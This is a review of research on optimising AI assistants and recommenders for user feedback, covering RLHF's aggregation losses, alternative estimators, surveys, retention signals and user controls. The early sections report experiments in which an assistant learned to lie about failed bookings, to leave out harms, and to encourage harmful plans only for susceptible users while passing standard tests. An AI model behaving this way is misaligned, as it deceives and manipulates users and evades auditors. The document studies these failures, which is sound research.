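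People who rate in hindsight also see only the result of the choice they made. In the study with real people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase could keep its high rating.

### Training on users who are easy to manipulate

Some users reward harmful behaviour even when they can see exactly what the assistant is saying. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an assistant learns from such users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For ethical and practical reasons, other language models played all the users. The main experiments started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 that behaved well in most of the test conversations.

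In one task, the assistant tries to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Reporting the error tends to earn a thumbs-down. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, as Lang and colleagues' model would predict. In another task, users asked for advice because they were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug abuse, theft or violence.

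Realistically, not everyone would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran versions of the therapy-style task in which only some users did. Even when these made up just 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background and earlier messages. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The ratings reward an assistant for telling the two groups apart and responding to each differently, because no single approach pleases both. Encouraging everyone would displease 98% of users, and giving everyone good advice would displease the other 2%. This risk is lower with paid raters because the assistant usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its response.

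Targeted harm is also hard to find. If an auditor reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 13% chance that none of them involves one of the 2% of users who are susceptible. Standard tests are even less likely to catch the harm, because their prompts may contain nothing that identifies a susceptible user. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the assistant trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model.

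Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **More safety training.** They mixed examples of safe and unsafe responses into each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style task, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the assistant's scores on the public tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- **Filtering the training data.** Another language model checked the conversations and removed those it considered harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter was worse at recognising this as harmful.

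The researchers wrote instructions that would make some simulated users reward harmful responses. The experiments therefore show what training can do with such users, but not how many exist or whether a deployed assistant has learned to target them. Williams and colleagues consider part of the advice task unrealistic, because users who follow the harmful advice have a good experience and then rate the assistant more highly. Repeating the experiments with larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also increased the harmful behaviour, so the effect was not specific to Llama.

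### Recommenders that shift preferences

A system can earn a user's approval by giving them what they want or by changing what they want to something easier to provide. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares two recommenders in a simulation where recommendations affect users' tastes. The first only maximises engagement, while the second is also penalised for shifting users' preferences. The table scores each recommender's choices according to three sets of preferences.

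| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users have at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | -0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | -1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only current engagement would pick the recommender without the penalty. By the other two standards, that recommender is much worse, because users have come to like things they would not otherwise have liked.

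These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company would have to estimate. Using estimates raised the score of the recommender without the penalty from -0.08 to 1.28 by users' initial preferences, and from -1.09 to 2.05 by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. The estimates made the problem look smaller than it was, although the recommender with the penalty still did better on both measures.

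There is much less evidence that systems shift real users' preferences in this way. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy come closest, but they measured people's judgements only right after a single exchange. Neither these experiments nor the three-month field experiment on Facebook and Instagram can rule out slower changes in tastes.

### Which preferences should a system satisfy?

If a system can change what people want, the instruction to satisfy their preferences no longer has one clear meaning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant cannot respect both her earlier wish and her present one.

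An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might find a third option and soothe her worries about her health, since this could make her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content with her diet, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases with a model in which a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, can change from one round to the next. Each state of mind has its own way of scoring what the system does. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy scores best under every state of mind the person could reach.

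In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the idea, so seeing one is worth -100 to him. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each one at 100. If the system does nothing in a round, he returns to his original views. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0 and there are ten rounds.

| Preferences used to judge each round | Show theories every time | Never show them | What this objective permits |
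|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has in that round | 800 | 0 | Overriding people's objections if they will approve later |
| Those Bob had at the start | -1,000 | 0 | Holding people to preferences they would have outgrown |
| Those Bob has at the end | 1,000 | 0 | Turning people into someone who approves of what the system did |

Recommenders that maximise total engagement over time come closest to the first objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The initial objection subtracts 100 and the nine later rounds add 900, so the system converts Bob.

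Training a reward model once and then optimising for it resembles the second objective. This protects Bob if he still holds his original views when the system learns his preferences. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and prevent him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while the client still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought.

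Making the system less far-sighted can help. If it considers only the next round, it will leave Bob alone, because showing him the first theory carries a penalty of 100 and brings no immediate benefit. However, Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence people, so this isn't a general solution.

Another possibility is to use the preferences Bob would have had without the system's influence, as in the last row of the table on recommenders. This also protects him, but someone has to decide what counts as no influence. Random recommendations change people's tastes too, as do friends, advertisements and other websites.

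A stricter rule would allow influence only when it is clearly desirable from every point of view the person might come to hold. It would prevent the system from converting Bob, but it could also prevent a tutor from encouraging a reluctant student. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that people might reasonably object to or is so restrictive that the system can often do nothing.

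We can't determine which objective is right from the scores alone. Suppose the system shows Bob difficult music instead of conspiracy theories, and he dislikes it at first but comes to love it, with the same scores as before. Many people would now think the system's influence was good for him. Our judgement of the influence has changed, but the scores don't include that judgement.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends and relatives whose wishes change, usually in ways both sides find acceptable, without a general theory of whose wishes should count. An assistant may be able to do the same, but its developers would have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable instead of defaulting to whatever objective is easiest to measure.

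## What is lost when many users' comparisons are pooled

A system that pools users' comparisons can serve them badly even if every user is well informed, has stable tastes and answers honestly. Suppose an assistant can answer a common question in style A or style B. Sixty users value A at 0.1 and B at 0, and 40 value B at 1 and A at 0. Average utility is 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B. But if everyone votes for the style they prefer, A wins 60 to 40, and a developer who follows the vote reduces average utility by a factor of about 6.7 compared with choosing B.

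The vote goes wrong because a comparison records which option a person prefers but barely how much. Each of the 60 would lose only 0.1 by getting B, yet their choices count as much as those of people with ten times as much at stake. (Economists disagree about whether one person's 0.1 can be compared with another's 1, but without such comparisons there is no average utility to maximise.)

### What inconsistent choices reveal about strength

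People don't always pick the option they prefer, and how often they pick the other one gives some information about how strong their preference is. Users who care little about the difference often pick the option they like less, so their votes partly cancel out. The table below applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each user's utilities, with the gap between them multiplied by β, the Boltzmann model's measure of reliability.

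| β | Chance that each of the 60 picks A | Chance that each of the 40 picks B | A's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 42% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 60% |

At β = 10, B wins the pooled comparison even though most users prefer A. Once β passes about 16, A wins.

If the formula is right, real raters are probably well below that point. At β = 16, someone choosing between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0 would pick the worse one about once in nine million comparisons. But the formula assumes that people choose inconsistently when their preference is weak, which isn't always true. A user who slightly prefers metric units may pick the metric answer every time, and then nobody can tell from the choices how little it matters. Some developers also discard the information in inconsistent choices.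 According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent projects reduce raters' judgements of each pair to a majority verdict and treat the disagreement as noise.

Even when the formula holds, strong preferences count for too little. At β = 10, a gap of 0.1 between the options raises the chance of picking the better one from 50% to 73%, while a gap of 1 raises it to almost 100%. The second gap is ten times as large but shifts the expected vote only about twice as much.

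### How bad the worst case can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by a method's distortion:

distortion = the largest possible value of (best achievable average utility / average utility delivered)

"Largest possible" means the worst case over all populations of users whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 means no loss. The definition assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so collecting more of the same data wouldn't reduce the distortion.

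They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(-β)) / (1 - exp(-β))

when there are many options. For large β this is about β/2, and at β = 10 it is 5.0.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons don't show which option is best. Suppose β is 10 and 31.6% of users value one special option at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 68.4% value the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. On average, the special option is worth 0.316 and each of the others 0.068, a ratio of 4.6. Yet every comparison splits 50–50, because the majority's weak preferences exactly offset the minority's strong ones. A developer who sees only these results has to guess which option is special. The ratio approaches 5.0 as the majority's preference weakens and the minority shrinks enough to keep the comparisons at 50–50.

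Gölz and colleagues then compare three training methods:

- **RLHF** fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, as if they came from a single user. With enough data, this model ranks responses by the share of comparisons each would win against the other responses in the data. Voting theorists call this share the Borda count.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly to fit the comparisons. In this analysis it gives the same result as RLHF.
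- **Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF)** treats training as a game between two models, each trying to write the response that people prefer. It looks for a model that no rival would beat more than half the time, and this model may mix several kinds of response.

Developers usually limit how far the trained model can move from the original, so the table also gives the distortion under such a limit. The "best achievable" utility is then the highest that any model within the same limit could deliver.

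| Method | Distortion with no limit on change | Distortion when the model must stay near the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most in proportion to β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best guarantee from one comparison per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |

NLHF achieves the best possible guarantee because it at least ties with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. That rival's average utility can be higher only to the extent that comparisons undercount strong preferences. But NLHF doesn't avoid the loss in the opening example. With only two options, it picks whichever wins the vote, so it also picks A once β passes about 16. The loss factor of 6.7 is within NLHF's guarantee, which is about 8 at that value of β.

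### Why it matters which responses people compare

RLHF does so much worse under a limit on how far training can change the model because its scores depend on which responses people compared. Suppose, in an example based on Gölz and colleagues' proof, that β is 10 and users ask for help with a maths problem. For 99% of them, a full solution is worth 1, a hint 0.1 and a joke 0. For the other 1%, a joke is worth 1 and the other responses 0. The original model almost never writes full solutions, and the limit is strict, so training can only shift it between hints and jokes.

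Now suppose full solutions are 100 times as common in the comparison data as either hints or jokes. Against a full solution, the joke wins about 1% of the time, because some users want jokes. The hint wins only about 0.5% of the time, because those users don't care whether they get a hint or a solution and choose at random. The joke therefore gets the higher score, and RLHF trains the model to tell jokes. Average utility is 0.01, whereas hints would have given 0.099.

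People prefer hints to jokes in 72% of direct comparisons. RLHF gives these comparisons little weight because they are rare, while NLHF uses them and picks hints. The example requires very lopsided data. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the original model.

Smaller imbalances can also change the result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with three responses in which raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Near-copies cause a similar problem. If a language model writes the same answer in ten slightly different ways, every other answer's score depends heavily on how it compares with that one. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others,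 although someone has to decide what counts as similar.

Pooling can also favour responses that few people like much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If all three lengths are equally common in the data and β is 1, medium summaries narrowly get the highest score. Two of the three groups prefer medium to long, and two prefer medium to short, but in each case the group that disagrees cares much more.

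### How large are typical losses?

These are mostly worst-case results, and they don't show how much users of real assistants lose. For example, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user picks the worst option over the best 1% of the time. That corresponds to a β of about 4.6, for which NLHF guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the best achievable utility. For RLHF with no limit on change, the upper bound is about 5.5.

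Researchers rarely measure these losses because they need to know how strongly people prefer one option over another, which comparisons don't record. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoided this problem by using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other people's ratings to measure welfare. Under NLHF, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got about 78% of the welfare that the best choice for that group would have provided. This loss is far smaller than the theoretical worst case, but choosing between four coffees is also much simpler than judging an assistant's advice.

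Shirali and colleagues looked for reversals in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each of the four answers. The answer with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group, and a different answer had the highest average estimated utility. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner. Other Pew questions gave similar results. However, the utility estimates came from a model of how people choose, so the survey is better evidence that reversals can happen than of how much is lost when they do.

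### The sign estimator

No method can recover average utility from single comparisons in every population, but some can in populations that meet certain conditions. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes one such method, which requires only a small change to how developers train the reward model.

The usual method of pooling users' comparisons goes wrong because it gives users with firm preferences less weight than those who are nearly indifferent. If a user picks one response with probability p, the method in effect weights that user's preferences by p × (1 - p), averaged over all comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward adds up features of a response and that differences in those features follow a bell curve. On a comparison where the user picks one response 60% of the time, p × (1 - p) is 0.24. Where the user picks it 99% of the time, it is only 0.0099.

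The sign estimator ignores how large the gap between two scores is and considers only which response has the higher score:

1. For each comparison, add 1 if the higher-scoring response is the one the user picked, and subtract 1 if it isn't.
2. Adjust the reward model to make the total as high as possible.
3. Because the total changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, replace each jump with a smooth curve and make the curve steeper as training continues.

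This works if users' tastes are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every user who differs from the average in one direction, another differs equally in the opposite direction. Suppose half of users prefer B to A by 0.7 and the other half prefer A by 0.1, so B is better by 0.3 on average. If B became worse by 0.3 for everyone, the gaps would be 0.4 in each direction and the vote would be tied. B is better than that, so it wins. Under symmetry, the option with the higher average utility wins each vote, and a reward model that matches as many votes as possible ranks responses correctly.

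The opening example is asymmetric because a large group has a weak preference and a smaller group has a strong one. The sign estimator would also choose A in that example once β passes about 16. It can correct how RLHF combines votes across many pairs, but it can't recover a strong minority preference that is outvoted.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how likely each of them was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs, and the researchers calculated the group's true average preferences from these estimates. With 200,000 training comparisons, the usual method disagreed with those averages on about 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on less than 8%. The angle between the learned and true preferences was 63° with the usual method and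 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The simulated users' tastes weren't symmetric, so the sign estimator can help even when its main assumption fails.

This test measures how often the ranking is wrong, not how much welfare users lose, and a language model may not reproduce how much real people disagree. A later version of *The Sign Estimator*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds tests on real human feedback. In those tests, the method again predicted preferences more accurately than the usual one.

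The sign estimator also needs a lot of data. The proven bound on its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

### Getting more from each user

If each person makes only one comparison, a tied vote between two responses can't show whether everyone is indifferent or half the people strongly prefer each one. A second, similar comparison from each person can help, because people with strong preferences answer consistently and indifferent people don't. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of user there are and how common each type is.

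Response time is another clue to how strongly people feel. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a model from psychology in which people weigh evidence until they reach a threshold, so they decide faster when they care more. In the opening example, the 40 users who want B would tend to answer quickly and the 60 who want A would hesitate. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even from one anonymous choice per person. Their method also did better than standard methods on real and simulated data. But a developer would need to allow for the fact that people may also be slow because a response is long or because they are distracted.

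### Personalization and its limits

Personalization seems the obvious solution. If the assistant gave A to the 60 users and B to the 40, average utility would be 0.46, higher than with either style alone. Giving each group its favourite summary length would raise the average from 1.33 to 3. The assistant also wouldn't need data on how strongly anyone felt, because choosing for one person requires only the order of that person's preferences.

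Most users provide very little data, so Halpern and colleagues consider a separate model for each user infeasible. Developers instead assume that each user's tastes are a mix of a few common patterns, and they estimate that mix from a handful of choices. They can also sort users into groups, but each group then has less data. When Aouad and colleagues sorted their simulated users into two groups, the results were better than with the usual method, but the results worsened again with three or five groups. The sign estimator, which ignores who made each choice, did better than any of these.

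Brodkey and colleagues train one model that takes account of all the groups a user belongs to, such as an age group and a region. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, far too many to train on separately, but the data their method needs grows only slowly with the number of groups. In the coffee experiment, it reduced the distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. However, reaching a given accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users still takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as reaching it for the whole population. The groups must also help predict people's tastes. If the system can't distinguish users who want A from those who want B, it still pools their comparisons.

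Giving people what they prefer isn't always good for them. In the Meta experiments on sycophancy, a profile of the user could make an assistant too agreeable. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization may narrow the information people see. Shirali and colleagues argue that one model for everyone may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

Personalization also leaves out everyone except the user. A landlord may like a letter that frightens a tenant into leaving, but the tenant doesn't get to rate it. Other outputs, such as a meeting summary, go to many people at once, so the assistant can't tailor them to each reader. It has to weigh some people's slight preferences against other people's strong ones, and their choices alone don't show how strong each preference is.

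## Adding other evidence: surveys, later outcomes, user controls and written principles

Choices can't show how strongly people feel or whether they were glad afterwards, but a company can ask them. It can also track what happens later, let users state what they want in advance, or judge content by written standards. These methods all add information that clicks and ratings lack, though any of them can mislead.

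### Surveys about single items

Many platforms ask a small random sample of users about something they have just seen, for example whether a post was worth their time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which used such surveys. Random sampling helps because a small fraction of users produces most of the likes and clicks.

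Few people see the question, so the platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. The prediction counts towards an item's ranking alongside predicted clicks and likes. One platform reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that level, posts with predictions two standard deviations above the mean get answers that average only 0.4 standard deviations above it. Such weak predictions can still help, because the platform has many posts to choose from. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

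Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent version for short videos. Randomly chosen users rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests, and Meta weights the answers to correct for who responds, a method similar to propensity weighting. A small model then predicts these ratings, mostly from the main ranking system's existing predictions of what the user will do. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down.

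When Meta's earlier rules for guessing users' interests marked a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, and raised the share of true matches found from 45.4% to 66.1%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings increased by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and engagement rose by 5.2%.

These figures come from Meta itself, and some of the evidence that the model worked came from the same survey used to train it. The survey question also measures whether videos match users' interests, not whether watching them is good for users, so someone who can't stop watching cookery videos at midnight may truthfully answer that the videos match. Meta also reduces the five-point answers to two categories before training, which discards some of the information about strength of preference that pooled comparisons lack.

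Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Cunningham and colleagues' participants often got different results when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most answers are 4 or 5, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Users can rate only what the system showed them, so surveys don't remove the need for exploration.

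### Learning value from one reliable signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use a rare action instead of a survey. Twitter users could click "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assume that nobody does this to a notification they value. They call this click an anchor and use it to estimate how much each of the other actions reveals about value.

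Suppose users value half of their notifications and click "See less often" on 2% of the ones they don't value. If they click it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, which is a tenth of the 2% rate, then about a tenth of those notifications are unwanted and users value the other 90%.

This calculation assumes that replying doesn't itself change how likely someone is to click "See less often". The same assumption failed for opening a notification. People often opened one to see what it was and then decided they didn't want it, so an early version of the model treated opening as a sign of dislike. After the researchers allowed for this, the estimated probability that a user valued a notification rose from 0.32 to 0.65 for those they had opened and from 0.57 to 0.93 for those they had replied to.

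The figure for replies is surprisingly high, given that Epstein and colleagues later found almost no relation between people's values and the posts they replied to on X. The two studies measured different things, but a user who enjoys an argument, or can't resist one, may reply without clicking "See less often". Milli, Belli and Hardt checked that the model's estimates were plausible, and suggest comparing them with survey answers as a further test. They don't report testing whether ranking by estimated value left users better off.

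### Return visits as a target

If people open an app deliberately but keep watching on impulse, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume, return visits should be better evidence of value than time spent. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users as returning more often if recent items were worth more to them than a certain threshold, and less often otherwise. In the model, heavy use also reduces users' interest, which gives a service a reason to suggest a break. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues also use the timing of events to separate utility from engagement in *System-2 Recommenders*, a 2024 paper cited in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024).

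A platform may have to wait a long time to see the effect on return visits. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases:

- **YouTube** moved tabloid-style videos down its rankings. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was growing.
- **Facebook** gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

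Experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, which would have been too short to see the reversal in either case.

Another option is to ask people whether they expect to return. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large video platform how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding their answers to a model that already used their behaviour raised its accuracy at predicting next-day returns from 78% to 83%. Answers about interests or about whether a video was worth the user's time made no significant difference.

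The researchers then trained a model to predict the answer. The ranking system boosts a video if the predicted probability of a positive answer is above 0.76 and demotes it if the probability is below 0.38. In a 14-day test, "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%, but sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that these results don't establish that users benefit in the longer run.

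A more basic objection to all these targets is that people also return to things they regret. Someone who expects to scroll again tomorrow against their better judgement could honestly answer "very likely". A return visit may also be an impulsive choice when people open an app out of habit.

Evidence from real feeds also suggests caution, because return visits seem to make engagement ranking look much better than people's own judgements do. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users with a chronological feed came back substantially less, and that the difference lasted for months or years. In the Twitter audit, however, users said they only slightly preferred the engagement-based feed. These findings come from different platforms and use different measures.

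Retention is an even less reliable target for assistants. A person who gets good advice about a quarrel may have no reason to come back. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to the sycophantic model, so training on return visits could reward the same flattery as training on ratings.

### Asking later how things turned out

A company can ask users directly about regret or wellbeing, but single changes to a ranking have small effects on such broad measures. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the effects are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 requires about 157,000. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general wellbeing. Narrower questions work better. For example,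 one platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising overall wellbeing was hard.

Even a clear effect on wellbeing wouldn't show which of many recommendations or replies caused it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply may be reasonable, but over several weeks the replies can delay an honest look at the situation, an effect that a rating of any single reply would miss.

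Anderson and colleagues suggest three training signals, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to see the other person's perspective, although researchers would still have to check that these scores predict later outcomes. The second uses a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third uses outcomes collected over time to favour conversations that lead to less regret. Following up with users raises privacy concerns, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. Liang and colleagues' method avoids the wait by simulating hindsight, but the simulator's mistakes carry over into the training signal.

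A system that can estimate outcomes can also choose to recommend nothing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes recommending an outing only if it is sufficiently likely to be worth the trip. Suppose the restaurant across town is worth 5 to a user on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the trip subtracts 4. The outing has about a 69% chance of being worth it, so a recommender would suggest it with a threshold of 60% but not with one of 80%. A second rule compares the outing with the user's best alternative, such as the nearby café. The paper tests both rules on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe what a real user would have experienced otherwise.

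### How far ahead users must plan to steer an algorithm

Users can also try to correct a recommender by ignoring what they don't want to see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much foresight this takes. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users decide deliberately whether to accept an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers what kind of user each person is from the items they accept.

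Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works. A calm playlist is worth 10 to her, and she listens to 5 songs. A playlist by her favourite singer distracts her and is worth 8, but she listens to 10 songs. If enough other users want the singer, the service will recommend the singer first and keep doing this if she accepts.

If she refuses, she gets nothing this time. But the service infers that she is one of the users who want calm music, and recommends it from then on. Refusing costs her 8 now and gains her 2 on each later occasion, so she has to value more than four later occasions for it to be worthwhile. Counting the current one, her planning horizon must satisfy

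horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) - r(singer)) = 10 / (10 - 8) = 5

where r is the value of each playlist to her. (Shirali defines the horizon as 1/(1 - γ), where γ is how much the next occasion counts relative to the current one.) If her horizon is shorter, she accepts the singer every time and loses 2 on each occasion.

The required horizon grows as the tempting option gets closer in value to the better one. If the singer's playlist were worth 9.5, she would have to look more than 20 occasions ahead, although she would lose only 0.5 each time she gave in.

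### What one small costly signal changes

Now suppose the service adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it takes effort worth 1 to her. The service can tell from the button what kind of user she is, so she no longer has to refuse the singer outright. She still has to accept the singer slightly less than half the time, because otherwise the service would expect at least 5 songs of listening from the singer's playlist, as much as from the calm one.

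Pressing the button and accepting the singer about half the time is worth 0.5 × 8 - 1 = 3 on the first occasion. Steering the service now costs her 5 instead of 8, and the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. In general,

horizon > (r(calm) - (s × r(singer) - c)) / (r(calm) - r(singer))

where c is the cost of the signal and s is the listening time for calm music divided by that for the singer, here 0.5. The benefit shrinks as the button becomes harder to use, and disappears when c reaches 4.

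Exchanging slightly more information makes a large difference here, as it did with the "on the fence" message in Komiyama and Noda's policy. But Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows exactly how each type of user behaves. A real service might also ignore the button or misread it.

Real users also rarely use such controls. On most platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, at most a few percent of users did, not counting following accounts. One platform increased use up to tenfold, partly by making the controls easier to find. Even rare signals can be useful if a model generalises from them. Facebook trained a model to predict what people would dislike, partly using clicks on the small "X" in the corner of a post. Using the model to rank posts raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory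 content by 8–10%.

### Steering as a group

Some users try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had interacted with or avoided content to influence others' feeds. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to promote books by marginalised authors.

The researchers model a recommender that finds patterns in a table of users' ratings and keeps only the strongest. Suppose 90 readers give a popular novel a rating of 1 and a niche novel 0, while 10 readers do the opposite. The strengths of the two patterns (the table's singular values) are √90 ≈ 9.5 and √10 ≈ 3.2. If the recommender ignores patterns with strengths below 4.5, it learns nothing about the smaller group's taste.

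Now suppose 45 of the 90 also rate the niche novel at 0.9. The weaker pattern's strength rises to 4.7, and the recommender can offer the niche novel to the 10 readers who want it. The 45 still get the popular novel because they rate it higher. But if all 90 did this, the strength would fall to 2.3, because liking both novels would look like a single shared taste. Such a campaign therefore needs some coordination.

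Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign using data from the book site Goodreads. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, with very little effect on overall accuracy. However, the campaign included 80% of the users who mainly read popular books, far more than a real movement could expect to recruit. The platform can benefit too, because campaigners interact more than they otherwise would. Bots and groups that want to suppress someone else's work can use the same tactics, so a platform can't assume that coordinated activity shows what people want.

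### Feeds that follow written requests

A button can express little more than "less of this". With language models, users can describe what they want in a sentence, such as no war films or no politics after 8 p.m. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add such requests to an ordinary recommender:

score = usual score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

The weight w sets the balance between what users do and what they say. The researchers got better results by ranking films on each measure separately and then combining the ranks. Suppose one film is 1st by the usual score and 500th by the request, while another is 200th and 2nd. With equal weights, their average ranks are 250.5 and 101, so the second film ranks higher.

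The researchers had a language model judge films against simulated requests, then trained a much faster model on 220,000 of these judgements, because asking a language model to judge every item after every request would be far too slow. The faster model can search the whole catalogue, whereas many earlier systems only reordered a short list that the recommender had already produced.

In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, the system increased users' sense of control and their satisfaction with the recommendations, without reducing engagement. This result is encouraging, but the study was very small. The fast model's ability to interpret requests is also limited. When asked for films with a green ogre, it listed two *Shrek* films, then *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

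People sometimes request what they aspire to watch, like the woman who asked for Spanish lessons but watched comedy, so following requests exactly could make a feed worse. An adjustable w would let her discover this and change the balance. But participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop doubted that many people would write full sentences, since few use even simple buttons.

### Written principles and expert review

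Written standards can act as a check on users' reactions. Google, for example, pays raters to label search results according to written guidelines. Such checks are useful because engagement and quality often conflict. A 2019 Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale.

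AI developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both tell the models not to be sycophantic, and the constitution also warns against encouraging engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the user.

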